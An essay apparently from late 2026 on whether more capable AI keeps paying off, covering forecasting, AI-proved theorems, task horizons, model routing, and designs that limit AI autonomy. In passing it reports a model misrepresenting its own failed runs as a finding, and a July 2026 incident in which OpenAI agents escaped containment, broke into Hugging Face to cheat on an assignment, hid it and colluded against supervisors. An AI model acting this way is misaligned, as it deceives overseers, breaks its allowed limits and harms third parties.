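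A tie would not settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Their prediction would gain support if successive generations of models stopped at about the superforecasters' score, and lose support if scores kept falling. Many ForecastBench questions concern share prices, temperatures and other regular series of data, so a model could win the test without being any better at forecasting elections.

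Some evidence suggests that individual forecasters have room to improve. Averaging several people's forecasts usually gives a better score than most of them achieve alone, which couldn't happen if each person were as accurate as possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about teams, which can already average their members' forecasts.

Weather forecasting shows that a mature field can still have room to improve. Meteorologists had spent decades improving physics-based forecasts when Google DeepMind published GenCast, an AI weather model, in December 2024. GenCast beat the leading European system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather, but the older forecasts still contained error that a better method could remove.

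### Proofs that people had missed

A mathematician doesn't have to wait for events or collect data to prove a theorem. The theorem already follows from the axioms, and the difficulty is finding the proof. Theorem proving is therefore where we should most expect extra capability to help.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. During the wave of AI results in 2026, people and AI systems resolved 32 of the top hundred in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a year was four. Even the critics accept that the models can do this. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. It condemns AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark, but grants that models can solve major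 ones in many fields.

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain points where a particular function equals zero all have a real part of exactly 1/2. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In early October, OpenAI released a proof that none of them has a real part above 7/8, the first result of its kind. Just over six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis with the help of unreleased Claude models. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two companies had different models and budgets, but progress on this problem had clearly not levelled off.

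OpenAI's October release also gives an idea of how much room is left. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, with full solutions to 63% of those. More than nine-tenths of the problems therefore remain for a stronger model to try. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for odd cases that break a rule.

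Chollet could reply that the models are merely faster than mathematicians and have read more. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took three hours of ordinary computing and one to twenty million tokens, at a cost of very roughly \$100 to \$1,000. Including failed attempts would make the cost per result about eleven times higher, if they cost as much as successful ones. These estimates rule out the use of thousands of cooperating agents, which OpenAI had used on an earlier problem. But a person typing 40 words a minute would need about 300 to 6,000 hours to write that many tokens, so speed may well explain part of the success.

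The value of the proofs is less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The old method takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ data points, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that reduces the formula's value by less than a trillionth.

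Aaronson thinks immediate usefulness is the wrong test, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways, some of them practical. The value of the proofs then depends partly on how well people understand them. If people take years to absorb a few hundred papers, a model that produces thousands more will add little to human understanding in the meantime, unless AI also takes over understanding and applying them.

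### Jobs that take a person a day or more

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

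METR needed the harder tasks because models could already do nearly all of the old ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes an estimate from early 2026 that put the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few unsolved tasks left, METR could hardly have distinguished a plateau from a large improvement.

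The human completion times are also uncertain, because some people fail and METR has only estimates for some tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

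A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that range can't explain the growth in time horizons from 1 hour to 27 hours.

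Most of these tasks involve software, where a program can check the result, which also makes them easy to train on. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warned that this might not be true in areas where answers are hard to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured at Google. At OpenAI's ratio, a model credited with eight-hour tasks would be reliable only for tasks of about 15 minutes. Tests usually supply things that real jobs also depend on, such as clear instructions and all the necessary files, so some of the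 gap may close when companies give models better access to information, even if the models become no more intelligent.

METR has begun to test judgement too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

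The most direct statement about returns comes from a METR report on research at Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to that summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. The report covers one kind of work at one company, and Anthropic redacted much of it, so outsiders can't check the evidence.

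### Work that has to meet a standard

Epoch AI also gives models the work its own employees do, such as planning experiments and designing graphics, and grades them by the standard it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models of October, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

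*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models that tie on an index can therefore differ greatly in how well they do a particular job.

A model that scores 65% on a task can save less than 65% of the work, because someone has to check its draft and redo the faulty parts. Hong and colleagues point out that every one of these pieces of work would have gone back for revision. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to do a task alone, checking a model's draft takes two hours, and redoing the faulty part takes time in proportion to its share of the task. A 20% draft then saves nothing, a 65% draft saves 4.5 hours, and an 82% draft saves 6.2. A model so reliable that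 nobody has to check it saves all ten. Improving from 65% to 82% therefore saves another 1.7 hours, while the last 18 points save another 3.8 because they also remove the two-hour check.

The marginal return to capability can rise as a system approaches the standard a task requires, then fall to almost nothing once the system meets it. For example, an even better model would now add little to one of Epoch's tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped the task from the trial and now partly automates it.

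AI systems are much further from the ceiling on other professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and materials science. The highest score rose from 12% at the start of November 2026 to 19.3% by the end of the month. Safety filters lowered some scores in biology and cybersecurity, but scores in the other fields also had a lot of room to improve.

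Nobody can observe a plateau until some system has passed the point where it starts. Models have passed that point in making basic charts, where those more capable than Fable 5.1 can hardly do better, but not yet in choosing a research direction, where the best models are still worse than people. The economist Noah Smith suspects that AI will never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. He may be right, but the idea is hard to test without a good way to grade such decisions.

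### More minds instead of better ones

Smith's case for more machines instead of cleverer ones starts with how easily a company can add AI workers. It can build another data centre, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent would need about a century to do those 880,000 hours of work. Many of the agents probably explored dead ends or repeated one another, but a single mind of the same ability would have had to explore those paths one at a time.

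Customers can already pay for speed separately from capability. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic charges \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, and twice as much for the same model running 2.5 times as fast.

The other advantage Smith sees in AI is its capacity to handle data. Chinese companies refine rare earth metals cheaply because their workers have collected small tricks over four decades, many of them unwritten. A rival could record everything its employees and machines do and have an AI system look for improvements. Many of the experiments would fail, but the company could try far more of them. Smith thinks this would depend less on raw intelligence than on processing a lot of information quickly, though the refinery would still limit how fast anyone could test an idea.

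He also suggests that some parts of the world follow regular patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Language may be an example, since linguists never reduced it to a few simple laws, yet AI models learned to use it fluently. If plasmas or economies have similar patterns, a machine could exploit them by considering more data at once. This is speculation, and it blurs Smith's distinction, because finding patterns that no person can find looks a lot like intelligence.

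### What the strongest model is for

Paying for the most capable model is a waste on tasks where extra capability stops improving the result. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks can't justify Fable's price. These are judgements by heavy users, but benchmark prices also support them.

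In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 for about a fiftieth of the cost per task. Each of Wonder's eight extra points therefore cost about 220 times as much as each of Ember's 36.

A point on the index has no fixed value, so those figures may not show the steeply diminishing returns they appear to. The extra eight points might be the difference between a program that nearly works and one that works. Ember may also be unusually good value. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, so Wonder was not close to a ceiling on the index.

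### Thinking for too long

A designer can also decide how long a model reasons. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and longer reasoning often improves the answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) added the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop, which made it continue. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%.

Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used similar prompts and found that accuracy rose and then fell. On primary-school word problems, one model was right about 87% of the time when it used an average of 1,100 tokens, but only about 70% of the time at 16,000, nearly fifteen times as many.

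Deliberation of any length worsens performance on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) tested models on a task from psychology in which they see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and must judge whether new strings follow them too. People tend to do worse at such tasks when they put their reasoning into words. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored up to 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first.

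Thinking for longer can also make a model more likely to be misled by irrelevant detail. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) told models that someone had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and asked how many fruits the person had. Claude models were more likely to answer wrongly the longer they reasoned, apparently because they tried to use the probability. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted such distractions better but had other weaknesses, such as mistaking a new problem for a familiar one.

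All of these models are old, and newer ones may be better at deciding when to stop. The prompts may also have caused some of the loss in accuracy, since a model that keeps reading "Wait" could take it as a hint that its correct answer was wrong. A mind that could stop whenever it liked would lose nothing from being able to think for longer. These results are therefore evidence against forcing a system to deliberate, but much weaker evidence against building a more intelligent one.

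With the same amount of compute, several short attempts can be more accurate than one long chain of reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues had a model reason several times independently and took the most common answer, which improved accuracy by up to 20%. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it can't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Small errors in long jobs

Tests of single steps can make a small model look sufficient when it isn't. Sinha and colleagues, who calculated how errors accumulate over a hundred steps, also tested models on a long task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and named some of the words at every turn. The model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure was a failure to carry out the instructions.

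Nearly all the models got the first step right. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, but even Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models tested, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A designer who looked only at the first step would have seen no reason to choose a larger model.

The models also became less reliable as they went on, so the simple formula $p^t$ overestimated their success. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Letting the models reason before each answer eliminated the effect, but making them larger did not.

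Reasoning also let models complete many steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than a thousand and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, whereas models without reasoning struggled with even a few. So extra thinking helps with a long chain of dependent steps, although it can hurt performance on a simple question, such as one about two pieces of fruit. On a long job, removing old mistakes from the record or checking the total halfway through may be as useful as using a larger model.

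### Sending each task to the right model

If tasks differ this much, using more than one model makes sense. A *router* chooses a model based on the task, before any model has answered, whereas a cascade runs the cheap model first and checks its answer.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built a cascade called FrugalGPT, which matched the best single model of the time on some data sets while cutting the cost by up to 98%. *RouteLLM* (Ong and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The routers kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting the cost by more than 85% on a test of conversation, 45% on a broad multiple-choice exam and 35% on school mathematics.

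On the conversation test, the weaker model alone scored almost 90% as high as GPT-4, so by reaching 95% the router recovered only about half of the difference between the two models. Savings depend on the mixture of tasks, because a router can't save much if most of them are hard.

Routers can fail. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned. The router broke down for part of the first day, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. The strong model was as capable as before, but fewer of the hard questions reached it.

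Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, combined routing and cascading and found that success depends above all on how well the system can estimate an answer's quality. To see how much this matters, consider a simple cascade in which the cheap model costs 1 per task and solves 80% of tasks. The strong model costs 50, the same ratio as between Muse Ember and Muse Wonder, and solves those tasks plus another 15% of the total. The checker costs nothing.

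| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 80% | 1 |
| Cascade with a checker that misses half the failures | 87.5% | 6 |
| Cascade with a perfect checker | 95% | 11 |
| Strong model only | 95% | 50 |

A perfect checker sends the strong model only the 20% of tasks that the cheap model fails, which adds $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ to the cost. The cascade then solves as many tasks as the strong model for less than a quarter of the price. A checker that misses half the failures sends on only 10% of the tasks, and the strong model solves three-quarters of those. The cascade then costs less because fewer failed tasks reach the strong model, but more mistakes go uncorrected.

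The best arrangement depends on what a failure costs. Passing on a failed task costs 50 and works three times in four, so each additional success costs about 67. If a failure does less harm than that, the cheap model should work alone. With the faulty checker, using the strong model for everything costs another 44 per task and prevents 7.5 more failures in every hundred tasks, so it is the best choice once a failure costs more than

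$$\frac{44}{0.075} \approx 587$$

A shop that recommends films should probably use the cheap model. A hospital that calculates drug doses may need the strong model for every task, unless it can improve the checker. With a perfect checker, the easy tasks never need the strong model, however serious a failure would be.

Checkers can also raise false alarms. If one catches every failure but rejects a quarter of the correct answers, the strong model receives 40% of the tasks and the average cost rises from 11 to 21. Checking may also be expensive. A human expert who charged 39 per task would cancel out the perfect checker's savings.

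When the cheap model fails by chance, it is better to let it try again than to switch to the strong model. If each attempt independently succeeded 80% of the time and a free, perfect checker caught every failure, up to three attempts would solve 99.2% of tasks, with an average of 1.24 attempts per task. Real failures are rarely this independent, because some tasks are beyond the model's ability. A designer can identify those tasks by running the cheap model several more times on the ones it failed. The strong model is needed for those it never gets right.

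Mathematics is well suited to such arrangements because proof-checking software can reject a faulty proof from any model. Programmers can run tests, which catch many but not all mistakes. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's election until the votes are counted, so whoever wants one has to choose a model based on the question alone.

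## Design arguments for one general mind or many limited ones

A cascade works only if something checks the answers, and a designer has to decide where to put the check. The computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark took up this problem for computer networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984).

### A simple network with checks at its ends

Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them to B, and B reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. A's disk may return bad data, the software on either computer may make a copying mistake, a memory chip may flip a bit, the network may lose or damage a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

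Saltzer and colleagues preferred a single check at the end to making every step more reliable, which would require faultless software, much of it written by other people. A stores the file with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the contents so that almost any error changes it. After B writes the file, it reads the file back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the numbers differ, the computers try again.

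With this check in place, a perfect network would not make the copy more accurate, because the check already catches errors from the network. B would still need the check to catch errors from the disks and the software. A more intelligent network wouldn't help either, because it can't detect what happens on B's disk.

Programmers at MIT once relied on the network instead. It checked each packet on its way between gateways, the computers that join local networks, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps damaged the source code of an operating system, and the owners had to correct their files by hand from old printouts.

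Some checking inside the network is still worthwhile because it saves time. If the network loses one packet in a hundred, for example, it can resend only the lost packets, so the computers don't have to resend the whole file after any loss.

| Packets in the file | Chance that all arrive the first time | Average packets sent if any loss means starting again | Average packets sent if the network replaces lost ones |
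|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 11 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 273 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 23 million | 1,010 |

A little reliability in the network therefore makes long transfers possible, but the network doesn't need to be perfectly reliable. Extra functions burden everyone who uses the network, including people who don't want them. In a telephone call, for instance, waiting for a damaged packet to be resent is worse than hearing a crackle, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than delay.

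Calculating a checksum takes hardly any intelligence, although engineers often summarise the result as a stupid network with intelligent ends. The ends do the checking because they have the information it needs, so intelligence is wasted in any part of a system that can't observe what it is supposed to judge.

The argument also assumes that whoever is at the ends wants the job done properly. Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* describes a follow-up paper from 2000 in which Clark recognised that the internet now had many users who did not have other people's interests at heart. The original paper had already allowed for one such case. If a designer fears that a program will send out secrets, the network can encrypt everything that leaves the computer, and a crude method will do. With AI, the designer may also distrust the program at the end.

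### Lem's artificial insects

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined replacing intelligent soldiers with unintelligent machines. His essay *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (1983), better known as "The Upside-down Evolution", is written as a review of a military history from 2105. In that history, aircraft become so expensive that a superpower can expect to afford only 20 to 25 new ones over eighty years, while bacteria produce computer circuits so cheaply that a handful costs no more than a handful of corn. Engineers stop trying to copy the human brain and instead copy the nervous systems of insects, which Lem calls artificial instinct. Swarms of tiny machines then drive human soldiers from the battlefield.

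Lem's first premise is that most work needs no intelligence. He puts the share of such jobs at 97.8%, a figure he invented. He says these jobs need a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, and that a digger wasp has all four. She paralyses a cricket, digs a burrow, goes inside to check for damp and ants, and only then drags the cricket in and lays an egg on it.

This premise depends on the tasks being narrow. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a wasp's cricket a short distance while she was inside her burrow. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. She repeated this about forty times as Fabre kept moving the cricket. Wasps from another colony changed their behaviour after two or three attempts, so not all insects are this rigid. But a machine with a fixed routine can be relied on only in situations its designer anticipated.

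The case for a swarm depends on its members being cheap and failing independently. Suppose a guided missile costs \$20,000 and hits its target 90% of the time, while a simple drone costs \$100 and succeeds 2% of the time. If the drones fail independently, 114 of them also have a 90% chance of at least one hit, since $1 - 0.98^{114} \approx 0.9$. They cost \$11,400, less than the missile. At \$200 each, they would cost \$22,800, and the missile would be the better choice. The swarm also loses if the drones share a weakness. If half of all targets have a decoy that fools every drone of this type, no number of drones can raise the chance of a hit above 50%.

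A "single-use soldier", a machine that makes one attack and explodes, has no time to benefit from what it learns. The ability to learn burdens fruit flies even when they aren't using it, and a similar burden would be wasted on such a machine. The ability would be more useful in a patrol robot that worked in the same streets for ten years.

Lem has three other premises, which don't depend on numbers, lifespan or task. He argues that instinct must be easier to build than intelligence because it evolved almost a billion years earlier. Engineering hasn't followed that order, since AI systems proved famous theorems before anyone had built a wasp-sized robot that could hunt and dig for itself. He also argues that small, scattered creatures survive disasters best, as insects survived the meteorite that killed the dinosaurs. That is a reason to make soldiers small, but it is a reason to make them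 simple only if intelligence needs a large body. Finally, he argues that a human soldier may run away to save his life, whereas a bee will die to defend the hive. That difference comes from what the soldier and the bee want, and an intelligent machine need not want to survive.

Lem is right that complicated machines are fragile, though he exaggerates. He writes that if each of a million parts fails one time in a million, a breakdown is certain. The chance that at least one part fails is actually

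$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

In Lem's story, the swarms become so complex that no general can command them, so computers take over the planning and design new kinds of insect. The units become simpler, while the whole system becomes more intelligent than any earlier army. The story therefore supports putting little intelligence in each soldier, but not limiting the intelligence of the mind in charge. The outcome is also bad for people, who can no longer tell a natural drought from an attack. In *Artificial Instinct*, Zebrowski (2021) reads Lem's robot stories as philosophy of AI whose lessons concern human and social failures more than technical ones.

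### Services in place of a single agent

The engineer Eric Drexler wants to divide up intelligence at every level, including the top. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI systems provide many separate services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. One of these services is to develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a single general mind could do. Drexler therefore sees "no compelling value" in building an *agent* with general intelligence, meaning a system that pursues its own goals in the world and improves itself.

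Drexler would limit the scope of a system's task but allow as much intelligence as the task can use. Translation is an example. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, because texts deal with all of these, but its job is only to turn one text into another. If developers reward quality and penalise wasted computing, training gives the system no incentive to apply its knowledge to anything else.

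He also separates learning from doing. A child has to learn and act with the same brain, whereas developers can train a system, test it and then freeze it. A finished translation system doesn't need the machinery that produced it, and leaving that machinery out saves resources throughout its use and makes its behaviour easier to predict. Different systems can also propose rival designs and look for faults in each other's work.

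Drexler admits there is no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents. Safe services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he expects somebody to do so unless others prevent it. Several harmless services might also interact so that together they behave like an agent nobody designed.

### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that limited systems will lose to agents. He was mainly arguing against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed *tool AI*. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries it out itself.

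Gwern's first argument is economic. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision of a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. People may eventually make the results worse too. In a form of chess where players may consult programs, they once contributed a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

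His second argument is that a system that learns to make good choices about its own thinking and learning will be more intelligent than one that can't make such choices. To answer a question well, a system has to choose which parts of the input to study, how long to think, what to look up and which examples to learn from. Each choice is an action that uses resources and can bring benefits, much like the steps in Russell and Wefald's value of computation.

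Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, above which a vaccine spoils. If each test gives a clear answer, a system that always tests the middle of the remaining range will narrow it to a tenth of a degree in ten tests. If somebody else picked the temperatures at random, the system would need about 2,000 tests to do as well on average. The advantage is smaller when time is the main constraint. If a test takes a week, the ten tests take ten weeks because they have to run one after another, whereas a big enough laboratory could run all 2,000 in the first week.

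Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is just a tool. This holds if the agent has learned when not to act and if the ability to act has no drawbacks. But Gwern acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train. Given these drawbacks, or the expected harm from a wrong action, a designer may still prefer the tool.

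Choosing what to compute is also different from acting freely in the world. Drexler has no objection to a translation program that decides which sentence needs more computation, or even to an agent with a limited job. Gwern thinks the difference is smaller than it looks, because there are many layers between a program's inner workings and its surroundings, and controlling each further layer makes the program more capable. *Tools want to become agents* argues similarly that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the tool itself may be the most useful resource available, and the best plan may then be to let it act.

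### How builders had combined them by 2026

Both men were partly right about how companies would build AI. Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general model such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra translates, writes programs and proves theorems. Sharing general knowledge between tasks turned out to be cheap, because a company pays to train the model once and can then use it for all of them.

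Drexler's picture better fits the systems built around the models. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he points out that systems with several components have become dominant, and that developers usually train a model, then freeze and deploy it. Routers, checkers and teams of agents with separate assignments all fit his description. He compares such systems with the organisation that sends a spacecraft to the Moon, where some teams propose plans, others criticise them, managers choose, and each unit does a limited job within a budget.

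Gwern's prediction has held up within each component, as models now decide how long to reason, what to search for and which programs to run. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says companies supply agents because customers want them and selling them is profitable. Still, much of a model's ability comes from pretraining on text it did not choose. Agency has been more useful for applying and extending that ability than for acquiring it.

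An incident in July 2026 is a harder test for Drexler's argument. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and admitted to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions.

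In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that bounded tasks don't lead systems to seek power, and that rival components with different roles are unlikely to conspire. The agents in July had a bounded task, yet they broke out to complete it and cooperated in secret. Drexler could answer that his design requires diverse critics and restricted communication, whereas these agents had found a way to exchange messages. The incident shows that a limited assignment won't by itself keep a system within limits, though it doesn't prove that Drexler's design would fail if its boundaries held. It also supports Gwern's point about layers, because these agents went from looking up an answer to breaking into another company.

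### Limiting autonomy, generality or intelligence

A designer can limit how intelligent a system is, how much it may do without permission (its *autonomy*) or how many kinds of task it covers (its *scope* or *generality*). The proposals that follow aim to protect people, whereas in Iain M. Banks's novels people keep simple machines below the level of consciousness for the machines' own sake.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that nobody should build artificial general intelligence for now. It is usually defined as AI at a human level, which leaves open which humans and which abilities count. Aguirre instead defines it as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

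Under this rule, a system could excel in one or two respects. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person, but it does little else and takes no action. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. The rule could also allow a model that answers questions on every subject, if a person had to carry out each suggestion. Aguirre calls such systems tools and argues in *Keep the Future Human* that they can give people almost everything they want from AI.

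Limiting autonomy is the least secure part of this scheme because others can restore it. A short program can run a model's suggestions on a computer and return the results, which lets the model act without a person. Rules that apply only to the company that trains a model would not cover someone else who adds such a program. Adding intelligence to a weak model is harder, which may be why Aguirre also wants to limit intelligence. The closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human* proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level, with the option of going further after strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion.

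Microsoft has chosen to limit autonomy and leave intelligence free to grow. In November 2025, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build a "humanist superintelligence". He promised that it would not be an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy, according to *Microsoft AI says it’ll make superintelligent AI that won’t be terrible* (Roth, 2025). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) separately tracks a model's ability to do expert work on its own and its ability to undermine human control. A model could be strong at expert work without being able to undermine control.

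In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail at a task rather than work around a rule to complete it. At the time, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

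Someone who weighs control against other benefits would give up a little of it for a large enough gain, but a model that follows this code ranks control first and should refuse however large the gain. Suppose an agent needs one more file to diagnose a patient but lacks permission to open it. It has to stop and ask, even if the doctor is asleep and the delay does harm. Microsoft would accept such losses so that a model never has to judge when breaking a rule is worth it. The code does not limit how intelligent the model may be, so the approach depends on whether training can make a very capable model obey it.

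### The bill against superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit the most capable systems. They announced a bill to do so on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, and it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

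The first definition limits intelligence and scope together. It would ban even a general system that could only answer questions, because the definition doesn't consider autonomy. It would allow a narrow system, however intelligent, unless that system met the second definition. Suleyman's humanist superintelligence would be illegal even if it obeyed every instruction. The sponsors would also prohibit some abilities that threaten human control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, gives the example of subverting shutdown commands.

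The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules for it. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

It is unclear how capable a system must be for the ban to apply. The summary sets the threshold at matching human performance, while the Senate office's announcement refers to systems that surpass human intelligence. This difference could decide whether today's best models are legal, since they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove but fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. A court would have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare a model with an average person or an expert. The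 magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

### What a ceiling would cost

The best argument for letting capability grow is that some problems need a more capable mind than a limit would allow. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and they might still be trying if AI had stopped at the level of a good mathematician. There may be diseases that no team of human-level minds will cure, however many copies work on them.

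AlphaFold is evidence for Aguirre's view that tools are enough, since a narrow program earned its makers a share of a Nobel Prize. But people had already identified the problem it solved and collected plenty of data on it. A system that chose the problem, planned the experiments and noticed an unexpected result would need to be intelligent and general, and it would work faster if it were also autonomous. How much a ceiling would slow medical progress therefore depends on whether ideas or clinical trials are the main delay.

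Suppose that AI above the ceiling would prevent 5% of the world's 60 million deaths a year, and that AI below it could not prevent any of these. Keeping the ceiling for ten years would then cost 30 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, it would still save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than

$$\frac{30\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.4\%$$

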